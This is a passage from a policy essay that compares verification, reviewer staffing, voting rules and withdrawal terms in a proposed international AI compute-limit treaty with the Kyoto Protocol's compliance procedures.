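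Secrecy is a problem even for declared runs. Training code and data are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and Ukraine withheld much less sensitive industrial data from its reviewers. Reviewers could examine the material at the data centre and take nothing away, as Scher and colleagues propose, or rerun samples on a cluster that both sides control. Both are reasonably good solutions for the technical evidence, although much of the equipment has yet to be built or tested. However, other states would have to trust conclusions they could not check, whereas Kyoto's review reports were public.

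Scher and colleagues expect much of the evidence to come from national spy agencies, which will not want to show it to the accused state. Under Kyoto, a country could see and comment on any information the Branch considered. A treaty could keep that right by letting intelligence trigger an inspection but never support a finding. This would be fair to the accused state, but some violations would go unpunished.

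Reviewers would also be scarce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and they cite one laboratory head who would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget. Most people qualified to check a run therefore work for the companies under review or their rivals. But reviewers would have far less to check than under Kyoto. By mid-2025 only 50 to 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and each run has one total, whereas an emissions inventory has hundreds of estimates. Automatic metering would reduce the work further. The shortage looks manageable if governments pay for the staff, which they were reluctant to do under Kyoto.

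### States that can leave

Canada left the Protocol before anyone could judge whether it had met its target, and a compute limit would depend on much more powerful countries. Copying the Branch's voting rules could make matters worse. If the United States and China supplied the only two members from the regulated side, either member could block any finding by dissenting, because one vote out of two is not a majority. Barring members from cases against their own country would be a simple legal fix, but both governments would have to agree to it.

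Notice periods for withdrawal are a modest defence. Finke recommends four months, based on how fast a rival outside the agreement could build a large data centre. If the state in the example gave notice on 15 March, the day of the reviewers' report, it could leave on 15 July, only 22 days after the final decision, so any suspension would have almost no effect. The twelve months proposed by Scher and colleagues would leave time for both a decision and a suspension. Their proposal would also make a departing state give up its large chip clusters and leave it exposed to protective actions afterwards.

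These terms are weak against a great power because somebody would have to enforce them. Finke assumes that without shared control over one another's chips, a violation would mainly damage a state's reputation. Scher and colleagues mention one stronger option, switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, but they left it out of their draft. A state that accepted such a switch would give up the ability to walk away from the agreement, and neither government has shown any sign of wanting to do so.
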